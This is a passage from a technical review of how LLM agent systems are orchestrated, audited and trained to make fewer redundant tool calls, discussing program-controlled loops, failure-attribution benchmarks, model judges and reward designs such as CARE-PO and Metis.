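2. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, including its decisions about what to do next.
3. Each such decision therefore has some chance of being wrong, and over a long run the chances add up.
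4. A better model or prompt lowers the chance of error but can't guarantee that the model completes every step.
5. Only a program can give that guarantee, so the program should control the loop and call the model for tasks such as summarising.

Their example is a request to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that controls the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line program visits all eight.

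If each decision is right with probability 0.99 and any error ruins the run, a run of 100 decisions succeeds only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. Raising the probability to 0.999 increases this to about 90%. This calculation exaggerates the problem when a model can correct its mistakes, for instance by noticing the missing fifth page before it writes the report.

A model can skip a step even without random sampling. If engineers set it to always pick the most likely next token, it may skip the fifth page every time. The underlying difficulty is that nobody can prove in advance what the model will do with a new input. A loop in the program guarantees eight attempts but not eight correct results, because a website may be down or a summary may be wrong.

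Qi and colleagues report results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. Their system, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a program-controlled loop, scored 86.8% within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps when it controlled its own loop. It is safer to compare the scores for each category, because the two overall scores probably cover different tasks. No single weighting of the three listed categories reproduces all the overall scores in the comparison.

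| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a program-controlled loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

The improvement is large in all three. But Qi and colleagues don't report a version of their system with the same components but the model in charge of the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from taking control of the loop away from the model and how much comes from the rest of the system.

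In this design, each model call also gets the full context of the calls that led to it, but only a short summary of finished work. The model therefore doesn't have to reread a long history at every step. However, it could make new redundant calls if a summary leaves out a detail that a later step needs.

### Open-ended tasks and hybrid designs

Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure. They accept that a model may be the better choice for directing open-ended work, such as research with no fixed stages. In such research, a programmer can't write a loop over the right sources in advance because no one knows yet which sources those are.

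A hybrid design can keep some guarantees even then. For tasks such as exploring a program for security flaws, Qi and colleagues let the model choose each step, while code sets the maximum number of steps and the tests for stopping. The limit guarantees that the run ends, but not that the model finds every flaw. In the web-page example, the model could choose the order, and code could reject the report until all eight pages are in the ledger. A run might still fail, but it couldn't pass as complete with a page missing. This may be enough for many systems, and it requires much less rebuilding than moving the whole loop into code.

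### Rules learned from a model's decisions

Engineers can also have a language model write the rules, then run them without the model. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, did this for a simulated warehouse robot that gets stuck behind obstacles missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor decides whether the robot should carry on, wait, plan a new route, call a person or take another recovery action.

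A *decision tree*, a set of rules applied as a series of simple tests, handles familiar situations. For anything else, the software queries the language model GPT-6 Luna. The model's answer becomes a trusted rule once the model has confirmed it in more than one run. Over 200 practice layouts, queries to the model fell from 1.8 per run to 0.1.

Ceder and colleagues then tested the finished tree, without the model, on 20 new layouts. They counted a result as correct if the robot reached its goal or called a person when no route existed.

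| Supervisor | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Language model at every decision | 16.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 |
| Learned tree | 18.3 |

The tree did slightly better than the model that taught it, by only two layouts, and was far faster, taking about 6 microseconds per answer instead of 1.5 seconds. On 100 further layouts, it did no better than the hand-written rules, with 94.7 correct to their 95. People had already chosen the robot's possible actions, the measurements the tree could use, and most of its thresholds. The tests therefore don't show how well the method handles situations its designers didn't anticipate, and handling those is its main attraction.

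Learned rules can also preserve a model's bad habits. GPT-6 Luna's first rule for pedestrians was to wait, which seemed to work because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot then moved. Ceder and colleagues replayed each run without the wait to see whether it was needed. After ten waits had proved unnecessary or harmful, the software retired the rule. Even so, only 41% of the recovery actions during practice were needed, compared with 67% under the hand-written rules. When the same layout came up repeatedly, GPT-6 Luna sometimes taught the retired rule again.

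### What the central model adds to ENWAR

In ENWAR's routine cycle, the central model has little left to decide, because the policy selects the predictors in about 2 milliseconds and the handover specialist applies a fixed rule. If every cycle needs a beam and a blockage prediction, a short program could look up the recommended sensors, run both predictors and apply the handover rule.

If a program replaced the central model, which takes 222.7 milliseconds, the slowest cycle would take about 67 milliseconds instead of 289.7. That would leave time for three more blockage predictions in sequence. The program also couldn't repeat a call, depart from the policy or omit a required step unless a programmer had written it to do so.

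The central model could still be useful in cases that the flags and fixed rules don't cover. It can interpret a user's question and decide that only the perception specialist is relevant. It also receives details that the flags omit, such as each sensor's exact degradation. None of this has to delay the routine cycle. Ceder and colleagues' robot never waits for the language model to answer. ENWAR could likewise let the central model propose an exception, which code would check before it takes effect a few cycles later.

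Nazar and colleagues' ablation can't show how much the central model contributes to control, because every version includes a language model and the score measures answers to questions. A direct test would be to run the short program and the full system on the same scenes and compare their beams, blockage warnings and handovers. If the central model always followed the policy, the full system would select the same predictors as the short program, but more than 200 milliseconds later.

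## Auditing finished runs

A run-time check must finish within the time the system allows and can use only what has happened so far, whereas an auditor has no such deadline and knows how the run ended. An audit can also find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only if the trace contains the evidence.

### What a trace has to record

Each kind of failure requires its own evidence.

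| Failure | What the trace must contain | What an auditor could otherwise confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant call | Each call's specialist, inputs, result and time, and the text in the central model's context at that moment | A wasteful repeat with a fresh measurement |
| Ignoring the policy | The recommendation as the policy issued it and as the central model received it | A misreading with a fault in the software between them |
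| Unjustified omission | The required calls, listed independently of the central model, and why the run ended | A missing step with a step the task didn't need |
| Unsupported justification | The stated reason, the facts it cites, and whether the model wrote it before or after the call | A reason that could have guided the choice with one added later |

ENWAR 3.0's published scene lacks the first kind of evidence, so nobody can tell whether its repeated calls were redundant.

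Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a fuller record of a run helps in finding the cause of its failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems and saved all of the models' inputs and outputs. Human experts marked the component and step responsible for each failure. A language model that could search the records then tried to identify the same component and step.

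| Trace available to the model | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the models' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Auditors need the inputs because a list of outputs shows only the order of events. For example, if a central model acts on an outdated price, the auditor has to know whether the current price was in the model's context. If it was, the model failed to use it; otherwise, the fault is in whatever should have supplied it.

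Even with a better record, the model found the exact step in only 30% of the runs. Letting it restart the system from a suspected step and test a correction raised its accuracy only to 33%.

### Fourteen types of failure

An auditor also needs definitions of the failures to look for. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived a list of failures called MAST from 150 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines of text. The traces came from five frameworks, software packages for building systems out of several language models.

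Six experts used *grounded theory*, a method from social research that derives categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They labelled each problem they found, compared it with earlier ones, and revised the categories until they found nothing new in further traces. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

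$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but these annotators had just settled the definitions together. On traces from two other frameworks it was 0.79, a better guide to how well the definitions work on new material.

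Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They then had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger collection of runs. Given the definitions and some worked examples, o1 matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58.

The 94% overstates how well the judge detects failures, because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported. Together, the three percentages imply that the experts marked a failure in only about 16% of the combinations of trace and failure type. A judge that never reported a failure would therefore have scored about 84%.

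### What the percentages count

The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Several of the 14 types resemble the failures of a central model.

| MAST type | Share of all labels | Closest failure of a central model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% | Redundant call |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the action | 13.2% | Justification that contradicts the call |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% | Redundant call |
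| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Unjustified omission |
| Ending too early | 6.2% | Early stop |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Ignoring the policy |

These percentages must be shares of the labels rather than of the runs, because the figures for all 14 types add up to 100%. If the average run had two different labels, for example, about 31% of runs would contain a repeated step.

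The 1.9% covers messages between agents, which are mostly language models in these frameworks, so it doesn't show that central models rarely ignore recommendations from a separately trained upstream policy. Ignored input is also hard to identify. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information may look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost it.

Failure rates for different frameworks are not comparable because the frameworks did different work. In the sample of 30 traces per framework, HyperAgent repaired real software using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AG2 solved maths problems using GPT-4. A long repair has more opportunities for repeated steps than a short calculation, whichever framework is better. The overall percentages also mostly reflect three frameworks, AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces (83%).

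It is fairer to compare two frameworks on the same tasks. On a set of programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. An engineer would therefore look first at how MetaGPT checks its results.

The labels have also led to successful repairs. In ChatDev, the product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final decision improved task success by 9.4%. In a separate test, adding a check of the program against the overall goal improved task success by 15.6%.

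### Finding the step that caused a failure

An engineer can't tell from a label such as "ended too early" which earlier decision led to the problem. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test for identifying that decision. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent and the step responsible.

They look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If $Z(h) = 1$ means that run $h$ failed, and $h^{(k)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $k$ corrected, the decisive step is

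$$k^* = \min\{k : Z(h) = 1 \text{ and } Z(h^{(k)}) = 0\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after $k$ are also adjusted to be correct. This weakens the definition because, taken literally, the assumption makes the first mistake decisive even if the system recovered from it and later failed for another reason.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Magentic-One, a system in which a central model directs specialists for web browsing, files and code. The step marked in Who&When was a failure that the central model overcame by switching from the browsing specialist to the file specialist. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path. *AgentRx* therefore looks for the first failure from which the system never recovers.

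Chen and colleagues add the rule that when one component makes up a fact and a second is responsible for checking it, the decisive step is the failed check. Suppose a central model copies the wrong booking number, a checking specialist approves it, and the airline cancels the wrong flight. Who&When's definition selects the copying error as the decisive step, while Chen and colleagues' rule selects the approval. Repairing either step is useful, but a method that finds one scores zero on a test where the other is the correct answer.

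People also find the task slow and difficult. The three experts who labelled Who&When took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In Chen and colleagues' study, agreement between experts working independently was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The first automatic methods did poorly. Averaged over all conditions, the best method for identifying agents named the right one in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying steps found the exact one in 14.2%. The strongest results since then come from EMFA, a method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues tested on the same runs in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The table covers tests in which the judge did not have the correct answer to the original task. Among earlier methods, CHIEF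 came closest to EMFA on exact steps.

| Method | Right agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, Magentic-One | Exact step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole trace at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Model reads one step at a time (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 50.0% |

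The last column covers systems that an algorithm assembled for each task. Their runs had at most ten steps, so a random guess was right fairly often. Both 2025 methods did worse than random guessing.

EMFA works backwards from the wrong answer:

1. It finds the step at which the failure became visible.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It follows that map to find where an error entered, spread or was corrected.
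4. It searches separately for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress.
5. It picks up to four suspects and has a language model judge whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

The part of EMFA most relevant to redundant calls is its search for loops. For each loop, EMFA looks for the step that started or sustained the repetition. This is more useful to an engineer than a list of repeated calls, because the cause may be an unclear instruction several steps earlier. Without the loop search, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the generated systems, but on Magentic-One EMFA got only one fewer run right out of 58.

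EMFA leads CHIEF by only two runs out of 58 on Magentic-One and five or six out of 126 on the generated systems. Who&When also limits how well any method can do, because its traces contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably traced from outputs alone.

Errors by the central model may be especially hard to locate. Chen and colleagues attribute 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, to the component that plans and directs the work. In Magentic-One, these errors tend to come early. They divided that system's failures into thirds by when the decisive step occurred, and the judge found the exact step in 8% of the earliest third, 19% of the middle third and 52% of the latest. A bad plan may look reasonable until a specialist fails to carry it out, whereas a late mistake often leaves a visible contradiction.

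All of these methods start from a failed run, but the central model's three failures often leave the answer correct. An audit for those failures therefore has to include successful runs too.

### Giving the judge evidence from rules

AgentRx combines a model judge with explicit checks. A language model writes the checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the earlier steps of the run. Some checks are code, and others are statements that a language model evaluates. In one run, an assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that recounted the options in the tool's output and found a different number. The judge then receives the list of violations, with the evidence for each, and picks the first failure that the run did not recover from.

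Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs and report that it located the step 75% better, on average, than earlier methods. Much of that gain comes from a better judge and prompt. Comparing results from the same judge, GPT-5, with and without the added evidence shows how much the evidence contributes.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, with violations and a checklist |
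|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Runs from two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The checklist has yes-or-no questions for each type of failure. The evidence helped in two groups, by about four runs each, and made little or no difference in the others. Barke and colleagues report slightly higher headline figures because they use the best of several versions for each group. The best version for Flash scored 82.5% and used the checklist without any violations.

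Correctly identified violations can still point to the wrong cause. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a server fault, but most of the violations concerned how the system had written the query, which suggested an invalid call. In a Magentic-One run, the central model planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The evidence led the judge to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the system, long after the real mistake.

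The categories are also too broad to show how often each of a central model's three failures occurs. "Instruction or plan adherence failure" covers both skipping a required action and taking an unplanned one, so an omission and a redundant call can get the same label even though they need opposite remedies.

### How far to trust a model judge

Code is more reliable than a model judge for facts that the trace records exactly, such as whether two calls had the same inputs. It does badly when it checks a rule that is only a rough sign of the problem. For example, a judge considered 38% of ToolPulse's most common warnings mistaken. A simple rule can't determine whether a reworded search was worthwhile, or whether "dark image" was a good reason to add LiDAR.

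Model judges also tend to choose the visible symptom instead of its cause. *Diagnosing with Insights (2026)* reports that when GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human label, it often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the final check or submitting the answer. The safety filter in the Magentic-One run is a similar case, and the low accuracy on early failures fits the same pattern.

Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily solve this. The benefit depends on the judges' errors being independent, because if both make the same errors, their agreement gives false confidence. Combining coded rules with two model judges, as ToolFailBench does, is safer because code is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

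Rare failures are also hard to audit because a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it finds. Suppose a central model silently ignores its policy in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a judge has the same average error rates as the one used for MAST. The judge would find about 8 of the 10 but also flag about 28 of the other 990, so nearly four in five of its reports would be false. A person would have to review the flagged runs before anyone used them to retrain the model or change a rule.

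Judges are more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In Who&When's Magentic-One runs, all three original methods were wrong about most individual steps but agreed with the experts on which agent caused failure most often. This works when the judges' errors are scattered, but a consistent preference for late steps would distort the totals too.

A person with a rubric isn't automatically better. ENWAR's reviewers give a single score, which doesn't identify the faulty call, and one of them passed the response with the faulty beam comparison. MAST and AgentRx obtained close agreement between people by asking narrower questions and refining the definitions. For ENWAR, a reviewer could answer three:

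- Did the central model call a specialist twice with the same inputs and the same sensor reading?
- Did any call differ from the policy's recommendation without an acknowledgement?
- Is each stated reason true of the recorded values, and does it support the choice?

Code can answer the first question and most of the second, leaving people more time for the third.

Dividing the work also saves money. Barke and colleagues' judge cost about $0.05 per run alone and $0.18 with the cheaper way of generating checks. Their annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per run, or about $15 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small program that locates errors without generating text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

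Judging every run would be too expensive for some systems, even at five cents each. An ENWAR station completes 12,000 cycles an hour, so judging them all would cost $600 an hour, although its short traces should cost less to judge. Code could check every cycle, a model judge could examine the unusual ones, and people could review a small random sample. The sample must include runs that nothing flagged, because reviewing only flagged runs reveals false alarms but not missed failures.

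### Audits of working teams

Of the systems in these studies, Flash is the closest to everyday use because it follows troubleshooting guides for incidents in live cloud services. In its 42 failed runs, the most common critical failure was misinterpreting a tool's output (33%), followed by departing from the instructions or plan (24%). The sample is small, and because it includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often Flash fails.

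Larger teams must also keep track of who is doing what. In 2026, Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work. The remedy was a platform called Prove2Me, which recorded how the statements depended on one another and let agents search for results that others had already proved. DAPLab explains why the attempts failed but does not give a measured rate of duplication.

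*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.

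Such a database can also serve as an audit record. A simple query could find tasks that two agents claimed, which may be duplicated work, and tasks that an agent claimed but never finished, which may be dropped work. The query would miss cases where two agents proved the same result but named it differently, so an auditor would also have to compare what the statements mean.

How a team of agents is organised affects how easy it is to audit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble coordinating as equals with their own goals. A central model's calls have defined inputs and outputs, so the trace can show who received each task and what came back. When agents work as equals, an auditor may have to work out from their conversation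 how they divided the work.

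## Training the central model to call well

Audits and rules written in code deal with calls after the central model has chosen them. Training is meant to change what the model chooses, and the result depends on what the reward measures.

### Too many calls, or none

When training rewards only correct answers, even a call that is very unlikely to help is worth making, as explained earlier. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model made more and more redundant calls during such training. Calls don't always increase, however. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use image tools fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, perhaps because the tools seldom improved its answers.

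The obvious remedy is to subtract a small penalty for each call, but this can teach a model to make no calls at all. The reason lies in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the training algorithm behind most of these methods. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards within that group. A run with reward $R_i$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

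where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes the choices in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four runs at a hard question all fail, after 0, 2, 4 and 6 calls, and each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training reinforces the wrong answer that took no calls. A smaller penalty, such as 0.001 per call, gives this group the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

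Once the model has stopped calling tools, every run in a group has zero calls, so comparing the runs cannot teach it to start again. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can cause this, because the model stops using its tools before it has learned when they help.

OTC-PO combines correctness and the number of tool calls in one reward. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, report that it cut calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy and raised tool productivity, the number of correct answers per call, by up to 215.4%. The second figure adds little to the first, because a model that keeps its accuracy with 31.7% of the calls gets 3.15 times as many correct answers per call, an increase of 215%.

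OTC-PO compares each run with the correct run in its group that made the fewest calls. If the model guesses the answer correctly without a call in one of eight runs, the target for the other seven falls to zero calls. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC-PO lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in one case by 14.2%. The comparison is weak evidence about how OTC-PO performs on longer tasks, because it allowed at most one call per question and the original code for OTC-PO is not public.

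### A budget for each task

CARE-PO, the training method that Ye and colleagues developed after their study of removable calls, sets its target before training starts. A language model reduces an earlier successful run to its essential steps, and the number of steps left becomes the task's budget $B$. It also lists the facts those steps had to find. The budget is then checked with a second prompt and estimated again if it fails the check.

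Let $S$ be the number of calls in a run, $D$ the number that exactly repeat an earlier call, and $v$ the share of the listed facts that the run found. The cost of the run is

$$u = \frac{S + D}{B} + (1 - v),$$

so a repeated call counts twice, and missing half the facts costs as much as spending half the budget. The reward is

$$R = \big[c + (1 - c)\,b\,v\big] \cdot \big[1 + \lambda \tanh\big(\gamma(1 - u)\big)\big].$$

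The first bracket is the value of the answer. A correct answer ($c = 1$) is worth 1, and a wrong one ($c = 0$) earns partial credit of up to $b$ for the facts found. The second bracket is the efficiency factor. Its tanh term varies smoothly between −1 and 1 and is zero when $u = 1$. Ye and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which keeps the factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The parameter $\gamma$ (1 by default) controls how sharply the factor falls as the cost rises.

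Partial credit is at most 0.30, so a wrong answer earns less than 0.45 and a correct one earns more than 0.5. A failed run therefore can't outscore a successful one, however many calls it saves. The following table applies the formula to correct answers on a task with a budget of three calls.

| Calls made | Facts found | Cost $u$ | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different calls | All | 0.67 | 1.16 |
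| Three different calls | All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four different calls | All | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| Four calls, one a repeat | All | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| One call | Half | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| No calls | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The run with a repeat is counted as making five calls, which gives $u = 5/3$ and a factor of $1 + 0.5\tanh(-2/3) = 0.71$. A correct answer without calls gets no bonus, because the missing facts count for as much as the whole budget, and this removes the main incentive to guess.

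It also makes the reward a poor fit for questions the model can answer alone. On such a question, two calls that collect the listed facts earn 1.16, while answering directly earns 1.00, so training would favour the unneeded calls. In the fifth row, a model that finds half the facts with one call and then guesses correctly earns slightly more than one that finds them all in three. But the guess has to be right more than nine times in ten to be worthwhile, because a wrong answer earns so little.

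The double penalty applies only to exact repeats, so a reworded search that returns the same pages avoids it. In ENWAR 3.0, the reward would have to treat a query repeated after a new sensor reading as a different call.

Ye and colleagues also let the user choose low or high effort by adding a short instruction to the prompt. During training, $\gamma$ is 1.5 for low effort and about 0.67 for high effort, so the penalty for a call near the budget is 2.25 times as large at low effort. The four-call run with a repeat has a factor of 0.62 at low effort and 0.79 at high effort.

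As a final measure, Ye and colleagues add the earlier successful run to each group of eight attempts, to protect against groups in which every attempt fails without calling a tool. If all eight earn zero, the added run raises the group's average, so each failed attempt gets a negative advantage instead of none.

### Results at three model sizes

The table shows the success rate on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and the average number of calls per question. Ye and colleagues wrote their own version of OTC-PO for the comparison.

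| Qwen3.5 model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

CARE-PO cut calls in all six cases and raised the success rate in five. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, the difference in success rate was well within what chance could produce. High effort led to more correct answers than low effort only for that middle model, so the extra calls did not reliably improve accuracy.

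Much of the reduction in calls came from runs that were failing anyway. For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, 58.5% of the reduction came from runs that had used up the limit of 20 calls. A model judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding nothing, and 21% as necessary, which is about one necessary call per question. Losing these necessary calls did little damage on GAIA, where the training also prevented many runs from getting stuck.

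After training, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse at both low and high effort on all four sets of simpler questions that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training. Most of these questions need only two facts, so there are fewer unnecessary calls to remove. At low effort, the model made only 23% as many calls as before. Its success rate on one set, 2Wiki, fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The other two model sizes had no significant losses. The choice of training tasks may have contributed. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks whose original run had made at least twice as many calls as the budget, so the model may have learned to cut too many calls on other tasks.

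At this size, OTC-PO had the best combined score for success and calls on all four sets, ahead of CARE-PO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, however, OTC-PO lowered the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, while CARE-PO left it almost unchanged.

The 27-billion-parameter model collapsed under OTC-PO, averaging only 0.01 calls per run after 300 training steps, and Ye and colleagues had to use an earlier version of it for their tables. In a 1,000-step test, OTC-PO again ended with no calls and a lower success rate, while CARE-PO settled at about three calls per run. This is good evidence that CARE-PO is more stable than OTC-PO under the same conditions. Ye and colleagues also trained the largest model with a higher learning rate, which means bigger changes at each step, so the results don't show that large models are more likely to collapse.

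All of these tests used questions whose answers a program could check, and every training task needed an earlier successful run. An airline or a bank would first have to collect such runs and define success for each one.

### What fell from 98% to 2%

Metis, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images, can run Python and search the web. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports its best-known result, a fall in tool use from 98% to 2%. These figures compare how often two models used tools at all, one trained with standard GRPO and the other Metis. The paper's introduction describes the result as a fall in redundant calls, but its abstract refers to tool invocations, and the project page labels the same numbers "Tool Calls". The figures are not shares of calls that a reviewer had judged redundant.

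A fall in tool use to 2% doesn't show what share of calls was redundant before or after training. Some of the remaining calls could be wasteful, and training could have removed some that were needed. On three of the benchmarks, Metis was also 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate than the model trained with standard GRPO. This is better evidence that most of the missing calls were probably unnecessary for these questions.

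Yan and colleagues argue that when a single reward combines accuracy and efficiency, a large penalty on calls suppresses necessary ones and a small penalty has almost no effect. For example, a small penalty might deduct 0.01 per call from correct runs only. If two runs are correct, one after one call and the other after five, and two more are wrong, the rewards are 0.99, 0.95, 0 and 0. The correct runs then get advantages of 1.04 and 0.96, so training barely favours the one with fewer calls.

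Metis's training calculates two advantages instead. The first compares all the runs for accuracy. The second compares only the correct runs, using the reward

$$\frac{1}{T + 1}$$

for a run with $T$ calls. In the example, the two correct runs get +1 and −1 for efficiency. With a weight of 0.15 on efficiency, their combined signals are roughly 1.15 and 0.85, and the wrong runs stay at −1. If fewer than two runs are correct, the efficiency signal is zero, so the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to save calls.

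CARE-PO cut calls by up to 59% with a reward that combines accuracy and cost, so the claim that combined rewards fundamentally fail is too strong. Even a tiny penalty has its full effect when every run in a group is correct, just as it does in the group of four failures above.

The Metis formula rewards a model most for avoiding the first call. Going from one call to none raises the efficiency reward by 0.5, whereas going from ten to nine raises it by 0.009. This suits questions a model can often answer by looking at the image, but it is less suitable for long tasks in which some calls are essential and the waste comes from repeated calls.

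| Weight on efficiency | V*Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

Raising the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful calls. Accuracy on three of them was still higher than with no efficiency weight. The differences are small, and Yan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the best weight is uncertain.

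Metis's prompt also instructs it not to call tools to confirm information it already has. An airline that required a confirming tool call after each cancellation could not use this training unchanged, because both the prompt and the reward would discourage that call.

### Paying for money and time

A count of calls treats a database lookup and a long request to GPT-5 as equally expensive. Su and colleagues instead gave ToolOrchestra a reward based on money, elapsed time and the user's preferences. They scale each quantity between its lowest and highest value in a batch of runs, giving a list of numbers $M$, and multiply each by a weight from a list $P$:

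$$R = \begin{cases} M \cdot P & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A user gives a high weight to low spending if they care about cost, and to local search if they care about privacy.

Because every wrong answer earns zero, a quick failure scores no better than a slow one. This reward therefore does nothing to shorten failed runs, whereas shortening them produced most of the savings in CARE-PO's main example. It has no separate penalty for exact repeats, so repeating a cheap call lowers the reward very little. A repeat could even raise the reward if it used a tool the user preferred, because $M$ includes the number of calls to each tool. Su and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

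The training corrected the lopsided choices that had motivated it. When prompted to direct other models, GPT-5 sent 66% of its calls to GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-8B sent 73% to GPT-5. The trained model sent 33% each to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, 27% to Qwen3-32B and 6% to a programming model. It was also more accurate and cost less, which an even spread doesn't guarantee.

### Learning from selected runs

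Training can also use examples of good runs instead of penalizing each call. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* compares a model's attempts with and without tools on each question. If only the attempts with tools succeed, the model learns from the correct one with the fewest calls. If it can succeed without tools, it learns from a correct attempt that used none. If both kinds of attempt fail, this part of the training gives no signal, so it can't reward giving up early. Whether a call counts as needed therefore depends on what this particular model can do, which a uniform penalty per call can't capture.

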